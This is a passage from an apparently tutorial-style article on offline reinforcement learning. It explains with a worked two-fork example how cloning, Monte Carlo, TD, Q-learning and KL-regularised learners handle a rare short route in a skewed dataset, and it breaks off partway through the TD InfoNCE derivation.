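# Shortcut learning in skewed offline datasets: when policies follow the majority and miss rare short routes

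## Offline datasets and the ways a policy can learn from them

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for acting well from a fixed set of logs, without trying anything for itself. The logs record how others acted, such as human drivers, a robot or an earlier program. This is useful where trial and error is slow, expensive or dangerous. But the most common behaviour in the logs may be far from the best. For example, most recorded trips might take a long route while a few take a much shorter one. Some learners copy the majority and others find the short route, depending largely on what quantity they optimise.

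"Shortcut" here means a short route to a goal. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions because they rely on a misleading cue (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*). A driving program that turns left whenever it sees a certain parked van, because the van stood at the correct corner in every recording, has learned a shortcut in this second sense. The distinction matters because a good learner finds short routes but ignores misleading cues.

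### A town with a ring road

In a hypothetical town, everyone drives each morning from the same housing estate to the same office. At the first junction, a driver can join the ring road, which reaches the office in 20 steps, or turn into a side street, which reaches it in 8. A log records 100 trips, 95 by the ring road and 5 by the side street.

The *state* $s$ is the situation in which a driver chooses, here the car's position. The *action* $a$ is the choice, here a turn. A *trajectory* $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$ records one whole trip. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the *behaviour policy* $\beta$ is the one that produced the log. The behaviour policy can blend the policies of several drivers. Here it gives the side street a probability of 0.05, although none of the hundred drivers chose at random.

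The *goal* $g$ is the state the driver wants to reach. The *reward* $r$ is a number that scores each step, and the simplest scheme pays 1 for being at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Adding up the rewards from step $t$ onwards gives the *return*,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The discount is what creates a preference for short routes. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of $\gamma = 0.99$, under which a goal 15 steps away is worth 0.86 and one 17 steps away 0.84. In the town, with $\gamma = 0.95$, the side street is worth 0.66 and the ring road 0.36. Take the discount away and both routes earn exactly 1, so nothing in the numbers favours the side street. (A designer can get the preference back by charging 1 for every step, which makes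 the totals −8 and −20.)

Many datasets of this kind contain no rewards. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 85 datasets for testing goal-reaching methods, defines the task as learning from unlabelled trajectories to reach any state from any other in the fewest steps. Once someone names a goal, a program can compute the rewards by checking which states match it.

### Rare, absent and scattered

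The town's log is a *skewed dataset*: one way of acting is far more frequent than a better alternative. Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, expect such data to be common in practice, since good trajectories usually cost more to collect. Their example is also a driving one, a log with many trips by average drivers and few by very good ones. They measure the imbalance by how far returns spread above the average,

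$$\mathbb{V}_+ = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(G(\tau) - \mathbb{E}[G]\big)_+^2\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it, and the plus sign sets negative differences to zero. This is a measure of room for improvement more than of rarity. With two routes whose returns differ by $\Delta$, and a share $p$ of trips on the better one, it comes to $p(1-p)^2\Delta^2$. That peaks when a third of the trips are good and shrinks towards zero as good trips become very rare, which is just when a learner is most likely to overlook them.

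The five trips down the side street, though rare, are enough to show where it goes. If an alley also led off the first junction and no recorded driver had entered it, the data would not show where it goes, and no choice of objective could make up for that. *Coverage* is the general term for how often the data contain the states, actions or returns that a good policy needs. Rare data can still cause problems, since *For SALE* (2023) counts rare actions, along with unseen ones, among those whose values a neural network estimates poorly.

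A rare action is also different from a rare trajectory. If a short route passes through ten forks, and half the drivers independently go the right way at each one, every action on the route is common, but only about one trip in a thousand follows all of it. The log can also contain every piece of the short route without any single trajectory containing the whole. This would happen if all five side-street drivers ended their trips at a bakery halfway along, while other drivers started at the bakery and went on to the office. Recovering the route would then take *stitching*, which means combining parts of different trajectories. Park and colleagues point out in *OGBench* that stitching can be useful even when every recorded trajectory is optimal for its own goal, because the joined pieces reach goals that no single trip did.

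### Objectives that copy actions

*Behavioural cloning* is ordinary supervised learning, with the state as input and the recorded action as the answer to predict:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

A policy scores highest when its action probabilities match the frequencies in the log, so a perfect clone takes the side street at the town's junction one time in twenty. The formula doesn't include reward, which is reasonable if an expert produced the data, as Murphy assumes for this method.

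*Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning* adds a goal to the input. The logs needn't say what anyone was trying to do, because the method uses a state that the same trajectory reached later:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D},\; i<j}\big[\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i,\, g = s_j)\big].$$

This trick is called *hindsight relabelling*. If a driver sets out for the office but gets lost and ends up at the station, the record of the trip still shows how to get to the station. At step $t$, any state from $s_t$ to $s_T$ can serve as the goal, and *GCHR* (2025) gives the final state and a random later state as example choices.

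Hindsight Experience Replay also relabels trips, but it recomputes the rewards for the new goal and passes the result to a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which tries to maximise reward. Goal-conditioned cloning imitates the relabelled trip directly, without maximising reward. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies a drawback of this approach, which is that the policy learns only from positive examples. Training never penalises the lost driver's turns as a way to the office. For the same reason, a ring-road trip relabelled with the office as its goal counts as a success, and the formula doesn't account for its 20 steps.

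*Return-conditioned supervised learning* puts the trajectory's total reward $G(\tau)$ where the goal was:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\, G(\tau))\big].$$

In return-conditioned cloning, the user asks for a high return at test time and hopes to get the actions that went with high returns in the data. The best-known version, the decision transformer, conditions on the reward still to come. The user sets that number at the start, perhaps to the highest value in the training data, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. Murphy warns that this can fail badly in random environments, because some trajectories earned their high return by luck and a policy can copy only the actions. *RvS* (2021) groups goal-conditioned and return-conditioned cloning into a single family of methods that don't use value functions.

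### Objectives that estimate values

The *value* of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the return to expect after taking $a$ in $s$ and then following some policy. A *Monte Carlo estimate* gets it from whole recorded trajectories. For goal-reaching, Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, write it as

$$\min_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D},\; i\le j}\Big[\big(Q(s_i, a_i, s_j) - \gamma^{\,j-i}\big)^2\Big],$$

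where $j-i$ is the number of steps the trajectory took to get from one state to the other. Because the average is the number that minimises squared error, $Q$ settles on the average discounted outcome among trips that began this way and did arrive. Trips that never reached the goal drop out of the average, which is one way the estimate can flatter a risky action. Park and colleagues call the method simple, stable and often surprisingly good, though biased whenever the environment or the behaviour policy is random.

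*Temporal-difference (TD) learning* doesn't wait for the end of the trip. It takes one recorded step, from $s$ to the next state $s'$, and uses its own current estimate for everything after that:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size and $a'$ is the next action under the behaviour policy. Learning an estimate from another estimate is called *bootstrapping*. This form of the update is called SARSA, after the sequence $s, a, r, s', a'$. It evaluates the behaviour policy but does not improve on it. If some drivers stop at the bakery and others start there, the bakery's value comes from the drivers who went on to the office, and the update carries that value back to the junction, which a Monte Carlo average cannot do.

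*Q-learning* changes one term, replacing the value of the next action under $\beta$ with the value of the best one:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

The program now estimates the value of the best available behaviour instead of the behaviour in the log. Murphy notes that Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values, regardless of who drove, if the program keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, visits each pair infinitely often and lowers its step size properly. How often each action occurs in the log then doesn't affect the final values, as long as every action does occur. In a town without chance events, even five recorded trips can meet the requirement for infinite visits, because the program can replay them without limit.

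SARSA and Q-learning both bootstrap, but only Q-learning's updates each include *policy improvement*, the step from the behavior in the data to better behavior. When a Q-learner finds a short route that a behavior-cloned policy missed, either bootstrapping or policy improvement might be the reason.

### From values to a policy

Once a learner has a table of values, it still needs to derive a policy from them. With a few discrete actions, it can take the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. This also works on Monte Carlo and SARSA values, where it amounts to one round of policy improvement on top of the behaviour policy. A learner that never bootstraps can therefore still do better than its data. In *Transitive RL*, Park and colleagues hold that values of the behaviour policy are often sufficient in practice, even when the data are suboptimal.

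Robots have continuous actions, such as the force on each joint, and a program can't list them all and compare. One common solution trains a policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s, a^\pi, g) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s, g)\,\big],$$

where $a^\pi$ is the policy's own action, $a$ is the recorded one, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the cloning term pulls. A second solution, which *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) also lists among the standard ones, is weighted behavioural cloning. It imitates every recorded action but gives more weight to those with high values, typically in proportion to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. Rejection sampling, a third, draws $N$ candidate actions from a cloned policy and keeps the one with the highest value. All three begin from the data's own frequencies, and that can matter as much as the values do. With the side street at 5%,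 eight draws from a clone miss it about two times in three, and a perfect $Q$ cannot select an action that never came up.

### Why offline learners stay close to the data

The behaviour policy matters even though the values are supposed to sort good actions from bad, because those values can be wrong for actions missing from the data. When Q-learning updates the value of arriving at the junction, it takes the maximum over every action there, including the alley that nobody drove down. A neural network will return some number for the alley, which *For SALE* calls "effectively a guess". *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this problem *extrapolation error*, and the estimate can be arbitrarily bad without enough similar data nearby.

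Guesses that are too low do little harm, because the max ignores them. It picks out the ones that are too high. The statistical fact behind this is that for any random quantities $X_a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a X_a\big] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a],$$

so a max over noisy estimates comes out too high on average even when each estimate is right on average. Murphy illustrates it with a choice between stopping at once for a reward of 0 and moving to a state with many actions, each of which pays −0.1 on average with a lot of noise. Stopping is better, but a Q-learner may move on, because among so many noisy actions one usually looks good.

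Bootstrapping then passes the inflated value back to the states that lead there. According to *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021), neural networks can worsen the overestimation because they are smooth, so raising the value of one action also raises the values of unseen neighbouring actions, which can feed into the next target. An agent that could still act would drive into the alley, find a wall and correct its estimate, but an offline learner can't collect that experience.

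*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compares the size of recorded actions with the size of the actions that maximise a learned $Q$. The recorded actions averaged around 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible size, while the maximising actions almost always lay at the limit of what the system allowed, outside the range of the data.

Most offline methods therefore hold the policy near the log. Hong and colleagues write the common pattern as

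$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,C(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the estimated return of the policy and $C$ is a penalty for departing from the recorded action, for example the squared distance between the two. This is *behaviour regularisation*. Other methods work on the values. Conservative Q-learning pushes down the values of actions that the new policy favours and pushes up those of actions in the data. Implicit Q-learning never asks about unseen actions at all: it approximates the max using recorded actions only, by penalising estimates that are too low more heavily than estimates that are too high. With equal penalties it goes back to evaluating the behaviour policy.

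The penalty above counts every recorded action equally. At the town's junction, 95 recorded actions lead onto the ring road and 5 onto the side street, so a penalty meant to keep the policy out of the alley also pulls it away from the side street, the shortest way to work. A *support constraint* permits any action that appears in the data, however rare, so it would rule out the alley but still allow the side street.

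## A worked example: one skewed dataset, seven learners

The town with the ring road is easy because it has a single junction. A learner that records the outcome of each turn can identify the side street as quicker, even if few drivers took it. Two junctions in a row are harder because the value of the first turn depends on what happens at the second. The example below is constructed, not a published experiment, and is small enough to solve by hand.

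### Two forks

From a start state S, action A leads to the goal in 6 steps. Action B leads in 1 step to a middle state M, where a *hop* reaches the goal in 1 more step and a *detour* takes 10. All transitions are deterministic. The dataset holds 100 trajectories.

| Route | Steps | Trajectories | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60 | 0.590 |
| B, then the detour | 11 | 38 | 0.349 |
| B, then the hop | 2 | 2 | 0.900 |

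The step that reaches the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. With a discount of 0.9, a route of $k$ steps returns $0.9^{k-1}$. From M, the hop returns 1 and the detour returns $0.9^9 \approx 0.387$.

The best and worst routes both start with B, and 38 of the 40 trips that took B followed the worst route. Each learner below keeps a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair and trains until the entries stop changing. None of them uses a neural network, which could add approximation errors, so any difference between the learners comes from what they optimise.

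| Learner | Chance of B at S | Chance of the hop at M | Chance of the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Goal-conditioned cloning, discounted relabelling | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Return-conditioned cloning, asked for 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Greedy policy on Monte Carlo values | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Greedy policy on TD values of the behaviour policy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q-learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
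| Q-learning values, policy held near the data (temperature 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The same at temperature 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

(A *greedy* policy takes the action with the highest value in each state.)

### Copying the recorded actions

*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives the exact solution for a tabular behavioural clone. The clone's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the number of times $a$ was taken in $s$ in the data, divided by the number of visits to $s$. The clone therefore takes B with probability 40/100 and the hop with probability 2/40, so it follows the short route 2% of the time, the same rate as in the data. Its average return is 0.505.

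Taking the most frequent action in each state does a little better here because it always chooses A, for a return of 0.590. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) analyses this variant and splits its loss into two parts, one from states missing from the data and one from states where the best action is not the most frequent. The paper's guarantee assumes that the best action is taken more than half the time in the data. This assumption fails at both forks, and collecting more trips would only make it more certain that the most frequent action is the wrong one.

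For goal-conditioned cloning, the answer depends on how the learner picks the later states that serve as goals. Suppose it draws a time offset from a geometric distribution, as Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues do in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), so that each extra step makes a state 0.9 times as likely to become the goal. Quick trips then supply more examples of reaching the goal than slow ones. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, derived the policy that results:

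$$\pi(a \mid s, g) \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s)\, Q^\beta(s,a,g).$$

Here $Q^\beta$ is the value of taking an action and then following the behaviour policy. At S, action A has a weight of $0.6 \times 0.590 = 0.354$. The 40 trips that took B have an average return of 0.376, so B has a weight of $0.4 \times 0.376 = 0.150$ and a probability of 0.30. At M, the hop has a weight of $0.05 \times 1$ and the detour $0.95 \times 0.387$, so the hop's probability is 0.12. The probability of taking the short route is now $0.30 \times 0.12$, or 3.6%.

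Discounted relabelling rewards speed, but it multiplies the data's frequencies instead of replacing them. The average return rises from 0.505 to 0.538, consistent with the same paper's proof that the reweighted policy does at least as well as the policy that collected the data. This return is still lower than that of always taking A. B is also less likely than in the data, because its $Q^\beta$ value reflects the detours that usually followed it.

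Repeating the procedure would eventually fix this if the learner could collect fresh trips with each new policy and every trip aimed at the same goal. The hop would become more common each round, until B became the better choice. At first, though, the probability of B falls to 0.20, and it doesn't pass one half until the ninth round. With many goals, progress isn't guaranteed. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues built an example in which each round makes the policy worse, because relabelling pools the actions of agents that were heading for different goals.

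Without the discount in the relabelling, each trip counts once as an example of getting from S to the goal, and the short route drops back to 2%. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) bring speed in another way, by giving the policy the number of steps remaining as an extra input. If a user asks for the goal in 2 steps, only the two hop trips match the request, and the policy takes the short route. The preference for speed comes entirely from the user. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, their objective gives no incentive to find the shortest path, since it counts only whether the agent is at the goal when the episode ends.

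Return-conditioned cloning works in a similar way. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write its ideal policy as

$$\pi(a \mid s, G) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(G \mid s,a)}{P_\beta(G \mid s)},$$

where $P_\beta(G \mid s,a)$ is the share of trips through $s$ and $a$ that earned the return $G$. No trip that took A earned 0.9, while 5% of those that took B did, as did 2% of all trips. The probability of B is therefore $0.4 \times 0.05 / 0.02 = 1$, and the same calculation at M gives the hop a probability of 1. The rarity of the short route cancels out.

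This method is purely supervised, with no bootstrapping and no max, and it finds the rare route perfectly. However, the user has to know to ask for a return of 0.9, and the routes must have different returns, which they wouldn't without the discount. The data must also contain the short route as a complete trip, because this kind of policy cannot in general stitch together parts of different trips.

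### Valuing what the data did next

A Monte Carlo learner scores B by the average return of the 40 trips that took it:

$$Q(S,B) = \frac{38 \times 0.349 + 2 \times 0.9}{40} = 0.376,$$

against 0.590 for A. The greedy policy takes A. The averages are perfectly accurate, and the two-step trips are in there, but 38 slow trips outweigh them.

Park and colleagues note that when nothing is random, the optimal value of a state is the discount raised to the power of the length of the shortest path from it. By this rule, 0.376 would be the value of a route of about 10.3 steps. No such route exists. The value blends an 11-step route with a 2-step one, even though a driver at M is free to choose between them.

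The same table has the right answer at M, where the hop scores 1 and the detour 0.387. A car that somehow found itself at M would take the hop, but the greedy policy never goes there. This is why one fork is so much easier than two. At M, each action stands for one route, and the average over identical trips is the same whether there are two of them or two thousand. At S, action B stands for a mixture of routes, and its value depends on the proportions. If drivers at M take the hop a fraction $h$ of the time, B beats A when

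$$0.9\,\big[h + 0.387\,(1-h)\big] > 0.590,$$

which requires $h$ to be above 0.44. So 18 of the 40 trips through M would have to take the hop before a greedy Monte Carlo learner chose B. The dataset has two.

In contrastive reinforcement learning, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues train a network to tell states that followed an action from states picked at random. They prove that the resulting score is the value function of the policy that collected the data, up to a factor that depends only on the goal. In the two-fork example, the method would therefore rank A above B, as the averages do.

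TD evaluation of the behaviour policy computes $Q(S,B)$ from the value of M instead of from the returns of whole trips. The value of M is $0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.387 = 0.418$, which, discounted by one step, gives $Q(S,B) = 0.376$ again. TD and Monte Carlo agree here because every recorded visit to M came from S. Machado's lecture slides on reinforcement learning explain that, in general, TD learning on a fixed batch gives the values that would be correct for a model fitted to the batch, and these can differ from the average returns. In one example on the slides, the same state has a value of ¾ by TD and 0 by Monte Carlo.

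Adding 28 trips that start at M and take the hop makes Monte Carlo and TD evaluation differ. Monte Carlo still gives B a value of 0.376, since none of the new trips passed through S. TD evaluation pools all 68 visits to M, 30 of which were followed by the hop, and gives B a value of 0.592, just above A's. Bootstrapping can therefore recover a short route without a max in the target, as long as other trips include good choices further along the route. The original 100 trips did not provide that evidence.

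More accurate evaluation would not help either. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) corrects for the gap between how often actions occur in a batch and how often the policy under evaluation would take them, which gives better estimates from the same amount of data. But if the behaviour policy really takes the detour 95% of the time, even a perfect estimate of its value puts B well below A.

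### Putting improvement into the target

Q-learning values M by its best action instead of its average one:

$$Q(S,B) = 0 + 0.9 \times \max(1,\ 0.387) = 0.9.$$

The policy now takes B and then the hop. The proportions at M no longer affect the calculation, so one hop trip would work as well as two.

Once training has converged on this dataset, finding the route depends on whether the target includes policy improvement, not on whether the learner bootstraps. TD evaluation and Q-learning both bootstrap, but only Q-learning finds the route. Monte Carlo does not bootstrap, and it reaches the same answer as TD evaluation. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) makes the same distinction between two published methods. One-step RL uses Bellman's expectation equation, which averages over the behaviour policy's next actions, while implicit Q-learning uses the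 optimality equation, which takes the best next action.

Implicit Q-learning falls between the two. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, set the balance of its penalties with a number $\kappa$, the *expectile*, which runs from 0.5 (equal penalties) to 1. Recorded actions that turned out better than the current estimate of a state's value get weight $\kappa$, and those that turned out worse get $1-\kappa$. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as $\kappa$ approaches 1, the value approaches that of the best action in the data, however often that action appears.

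Short of that limit, frequency still counts. With the hop at 5% of visits to M, its share of the weight is

$$w = \frac{0.05\,\kappa}{0.05\,\kappa + 0.95\,(1-\kappa)},$$

and B beats A only when $w$ passes the same 0.44 as before, which takes an expectile of about 0.94. At 0.9, the setting that Kostrikov and colleagues used for their robot mazes, B comes out at 0.526 and the policy takes A. At 0.95 it comes out at 0.624 and the policy takes B. Pushing $\kappa$ still higher has a cost, since they report that the optimisation gets harder.

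They also ran an experiment quite close to the two-fork example. A U-shaped maze had one start, one goal and a reward of 10 for reaching it, and each move had a 25% chance of sending the agent to a random state. The dataset held 1 optimal trajectory and 99 trajectories of random actions, and the discount was again 0.9. The behaviour policy's values faded so quickly with distance from the goal that the policy built on them was highly suboptimal. Implicit Q-learning with an expectile of 0.95 produced values close to the optimal ones and a much better policy. The maze differs from the two-fork example in that most of its trajectories are random, whereas the majority in the two-fork example follows two definite routes.

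### A second round of evaluation

The max can also be taken outside the target, by alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it greedily, which is called *policy iteration*. The greedy policy from the Monte Carlo table chooses A at S and the hop at M. When we evaluate this policy instead of the original drivers, M is worth 1, because the policy always hops, so B is worth 0.9. A second greedy step then switches S from A to B, and the policy takes the short route. The first round changes the choice at M and the second changes the choice at S. A longer chain of forks can need more rounds.

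*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) sorts offline methods by how many rounds of evaluation and improvement they run. One-step methods evaluate the behaviour policy and improve on it once, while multi-step methods run further rounds. Stopping after one round was the better choice in most of the paper's experiments, although it looks like a clear mistake in the two-fork example. On data from a mediocre policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a one-step method scored 55.6. A multi-step version of the same method scored 40.8, and an iterative version, which switches between evaluation and improvement after every small update, scored 47.4.

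They give two reasons, and the first is already visible at M. The value of M under the behaviour policy was estimated from forty trips, but only two took the hop that the improved policy would take. Two are plenty with a table and no randomness, but may be too few with noise or a neural network, and the shortage gets worse as the policy moves away from the data.

The other reason is that rounds of improvement on the same data compound each other's errors. If each estimate carries an error $\varepsilon(s,a)$ that depends mostly on the data, the learned value behaves like the true value plus the value of collecting $\varepsilon$ as an extra reward:

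$$\hat{Q}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Each round of improvement makes the policy better at earning true reward, but also more likely to choose actions whose value is overestimated. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has one good state, with a reward of 1, and many bad ones with noisy rewards averaging −0.5. The policy was at its best after one round. In a second version, they changed the behaviour policy so that it covered the noisy states better but propagated reward from the good state less well. Multiple rounds then did much better than one.

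The two-fork example is an extreme case of that second version. Its estimates contain no error, and the behaviour policy almost completely hides the value of M. Purely random data on HalfCheetah also favoured more rounds: the one-step method scored 6.9, multi-step 13.7 and iterative 16.3. But adding a surprisingly small share of better trajectories to the random ones put the one-step method ahead.

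Kostrikov and colleagues found a similar split between kinds of task. One-step RL and implicit Q-learning scored about the same over nine locomotion datasets, with totals of 685 and 692. Over six datasets of a four-legged robot walking through mazes, one-step RL scored 125 and implicit Q-learning 378. They attribute the difference to near-optimal trajectories being common in the locomotion data but scarce or absent in the larger mazes. Rare routes explain only part of the maze result, however, because many of those mazes also require stitching.

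### How closeness to the data can hide a good value

The last learner has the right values from Q-learning and still has to stay near the data. Suppose it penalises the policy by $\alpha$ times its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the behaviour policy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In each state it solves

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

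*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short solution. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to 1, differentiate with respect to $\pi(a)$, and set the result to zero:

$$Q(a) - \alpha\Big(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(a) \propto \beta(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\alpha}.$$

The policy is the clone, reweighted exponentially towards actions with high values. When the *temperature* $\alpha$ is high, the policy stays close to the clone, and when it is low, the policy depends mostly on the values. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies*, train on the same form with $\eta = 1/\alpha$, and setting $\eta$ to zero gives pure cloning.

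At M, let $p$ be the hop's share of the data and $\Delta Q$ its advantage over the detour. The hop becomes the likelier choice when

$$p\,e^{\Delta Q/\alpha} > 1-p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha < \frac{\Delta Q}{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}} = \frac{0.613}{\ln 19} \approx 0.208.$$

Above this temperature, the learner correctly estimates that the hop is worth two and a half times as much as the detour, but it still usually takes the detour.

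The threshold at S is 0.76. B is likelier than A at any temperature below that, because B's value is 0.31 higher than A's and B is only slightly less common in the data. Between 0.21 and 0.76, the likeliest choices are B at S and the detour at M, so a policy that always took the likeliest action would follow the 11-step route, the worst of the three. Q-learning's value of 0.9 for B assumes a hop at M that the regularised policy usually doesn't make. At temperature 0.5, that policy hops on 15% of its visits to M, so B is worth only about 0.43 to it, less than A. Evaluating the regularised policy itself would reveal this.

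The threshold depends on rarity only through a logarithm, so making the hop much rarer lowers it only moderately. If the hop made up one in a thousand visits to M instead of one in twenty, the threshold would fall from 0.208 to 0.089. The threshold is also proportional to the gap in value, which discounting shrinks. If the goal were 20 steps further on, along a road that both routes share, the gap would shrink by a factor of eight and the threshold would fall to 0.025. A short cut early in a long journey is therefore easy to lose, even when it saves just as many steps. Feng and colleagues divide the advantages by their standard deviation to keep training stable, and this would also undo any shrinkage that affected all the advantages equally.

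With no discount and no charge per step, the gap would be zero, and the hop would stay at 5% at every temperature. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the general point that the reward, the reference policy, and the type and strength of the penalty together define the policy that KL-regularized training aims for. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes the related result that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the solution. The tilted policy can therefore get close to always hopping but never reach it. The same formula gives zero probability to any action that the behaviour policy never takes.

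### When the sample contains no short trip

The example fixes the number of hop trips at two. In sampled data, a behaviour policy that takes the short route 2% of the time has a $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, chance of producing 100 trips with no hop trips among them. It takes 149 trips to bring that chance below 5%. When the dataset has no hop trips, Q-learning gives B a value of 0.349 and takes A, which is then the best route in the dataset. Return-conditioned cloning has no table entry for a requested return of 0.9, because no trip matches it.

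## The gridworld with 95% long paths and 5% short paths

The published experiment closest to the town with the ring road used a simulated grid of 25 squares. In *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023, published at ICLR 2024), Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach recorded trips between one start and one goal, 95% of them along a long path and 5% along a short one. They trained two methods on these recordings. The method that used TD learning took the short path, while its Monte Carlo counterpart took the long one.

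The two methods share most of their design, but the TD method bootstraps and also evaluates a different policy than the Monte Carlo method does. Either difference could explain the result, so it isn't direct evidence that bootstrapping finds rare short routes.

### Predicting where an agent will end up

Both methods learn the *discounted state occupancy*. Suppose an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows a policy $\pi$, and after each step there is a chance of $1-\gamma$ that someone stops it. The occupancy of a state $g$ is the probability that the agent is at $g$ when it stops:

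$$p^\pi(g \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,P^\pi_t(g \mid s,a),$$

where $P^\pi_t(g \mid s,a)$ is the probability of being at $g$ exactly $t$ steps later. If the agent reaches $g$ after $k$ steps and stays there, the sum comes to $\gamma^{k-1}$, which is also the return of a $k$-step route in the two-fork example. Occupancy is therefore a goal-reaching value.

On a small grid, a program could store the occupancies in a table. A robot has too many possible states for that, so both methods train a neural network on a multiple-choice task instead. The network sees a state and an action, along with $N$ candidate states. One candidate, $g_1$, really did come later, and the rest are random states from the dataset. The network, called the *critic*, gives each candidate a score $f(s,a,g)$, and training raises the score of the right answer relative to the others. In symbols,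 it maximises the average of

$$\ell(g_1) = \log\frac{e^{f(s,a,g_1)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{f(s,a,g_i)}}.$$

This objective is called InfoNCE. To do well on it, the critic has to learn how much likelier each state is after this particular action than it is in general. The best possible critic satisfies

$$e^{f^*(s,a,g)} = \frac{p^\pi(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)\,c(s,a)},$$

where $p(g)$ is how often $g$ occurs in the dataset as a whole. The factor $c(s,a)$ can be any positive number. Adding the same amount to all the scores for one state and action changes the top and bottom of the fraction in $\ell$ equally, so training never settles how large that amount should be.

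The Monte Carlo version is the contrastive reinforcement learning (contrastive RL) method of Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues. It takes each positive example from later in the same recorded trajectory, with nearer states more likely to be chosen, and its critic learns the behaviour policy's values.

### Replacing the rest of the trip with an estimate

Zheng and colleagues derived a TD version, *TD InfoNCE*, which needs only single steps from the data. Occupancy has a recursive form, like any value. The agent stops right after its first step with probability $1-\gamma$, and otherwise carries on from the next state $s'$ with a next action $a'$:

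$$p^\pi(g \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(s'=g \mid s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[p^\pi(g \mid s',a')\big].$$

The average of $\ell$ over future states therefore splits into two parts,

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s')\big] \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{g\sim p^\pi(\cdot\mid s',a')}\big[\ell(g)\big].$$

The first part uses only the recorded next state. The second part requires states the agent would visit after taking $a'$ and then following $\pi$. No such sample exists if $\pi$ would act differently from the recorded drivers.

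The solution is *importance weighting*. Instead of drawing $g$ from the distribution it wants, the program draws $g$ at random from the dataset and multiplies its contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{g\sim p(g)}\left[\frac{p^\pi(g \mid s',a')}{p(g)}\,\ell(g)\right].$$

This ratio is, up to the factor $c$, what the critic already estimates. Dividing by the average over the candidates removes $c$ and gives the weight

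$$w(s',a',g) = \frac{e^{f(s',a',g)}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{f(s',a',g_i)}}.$$

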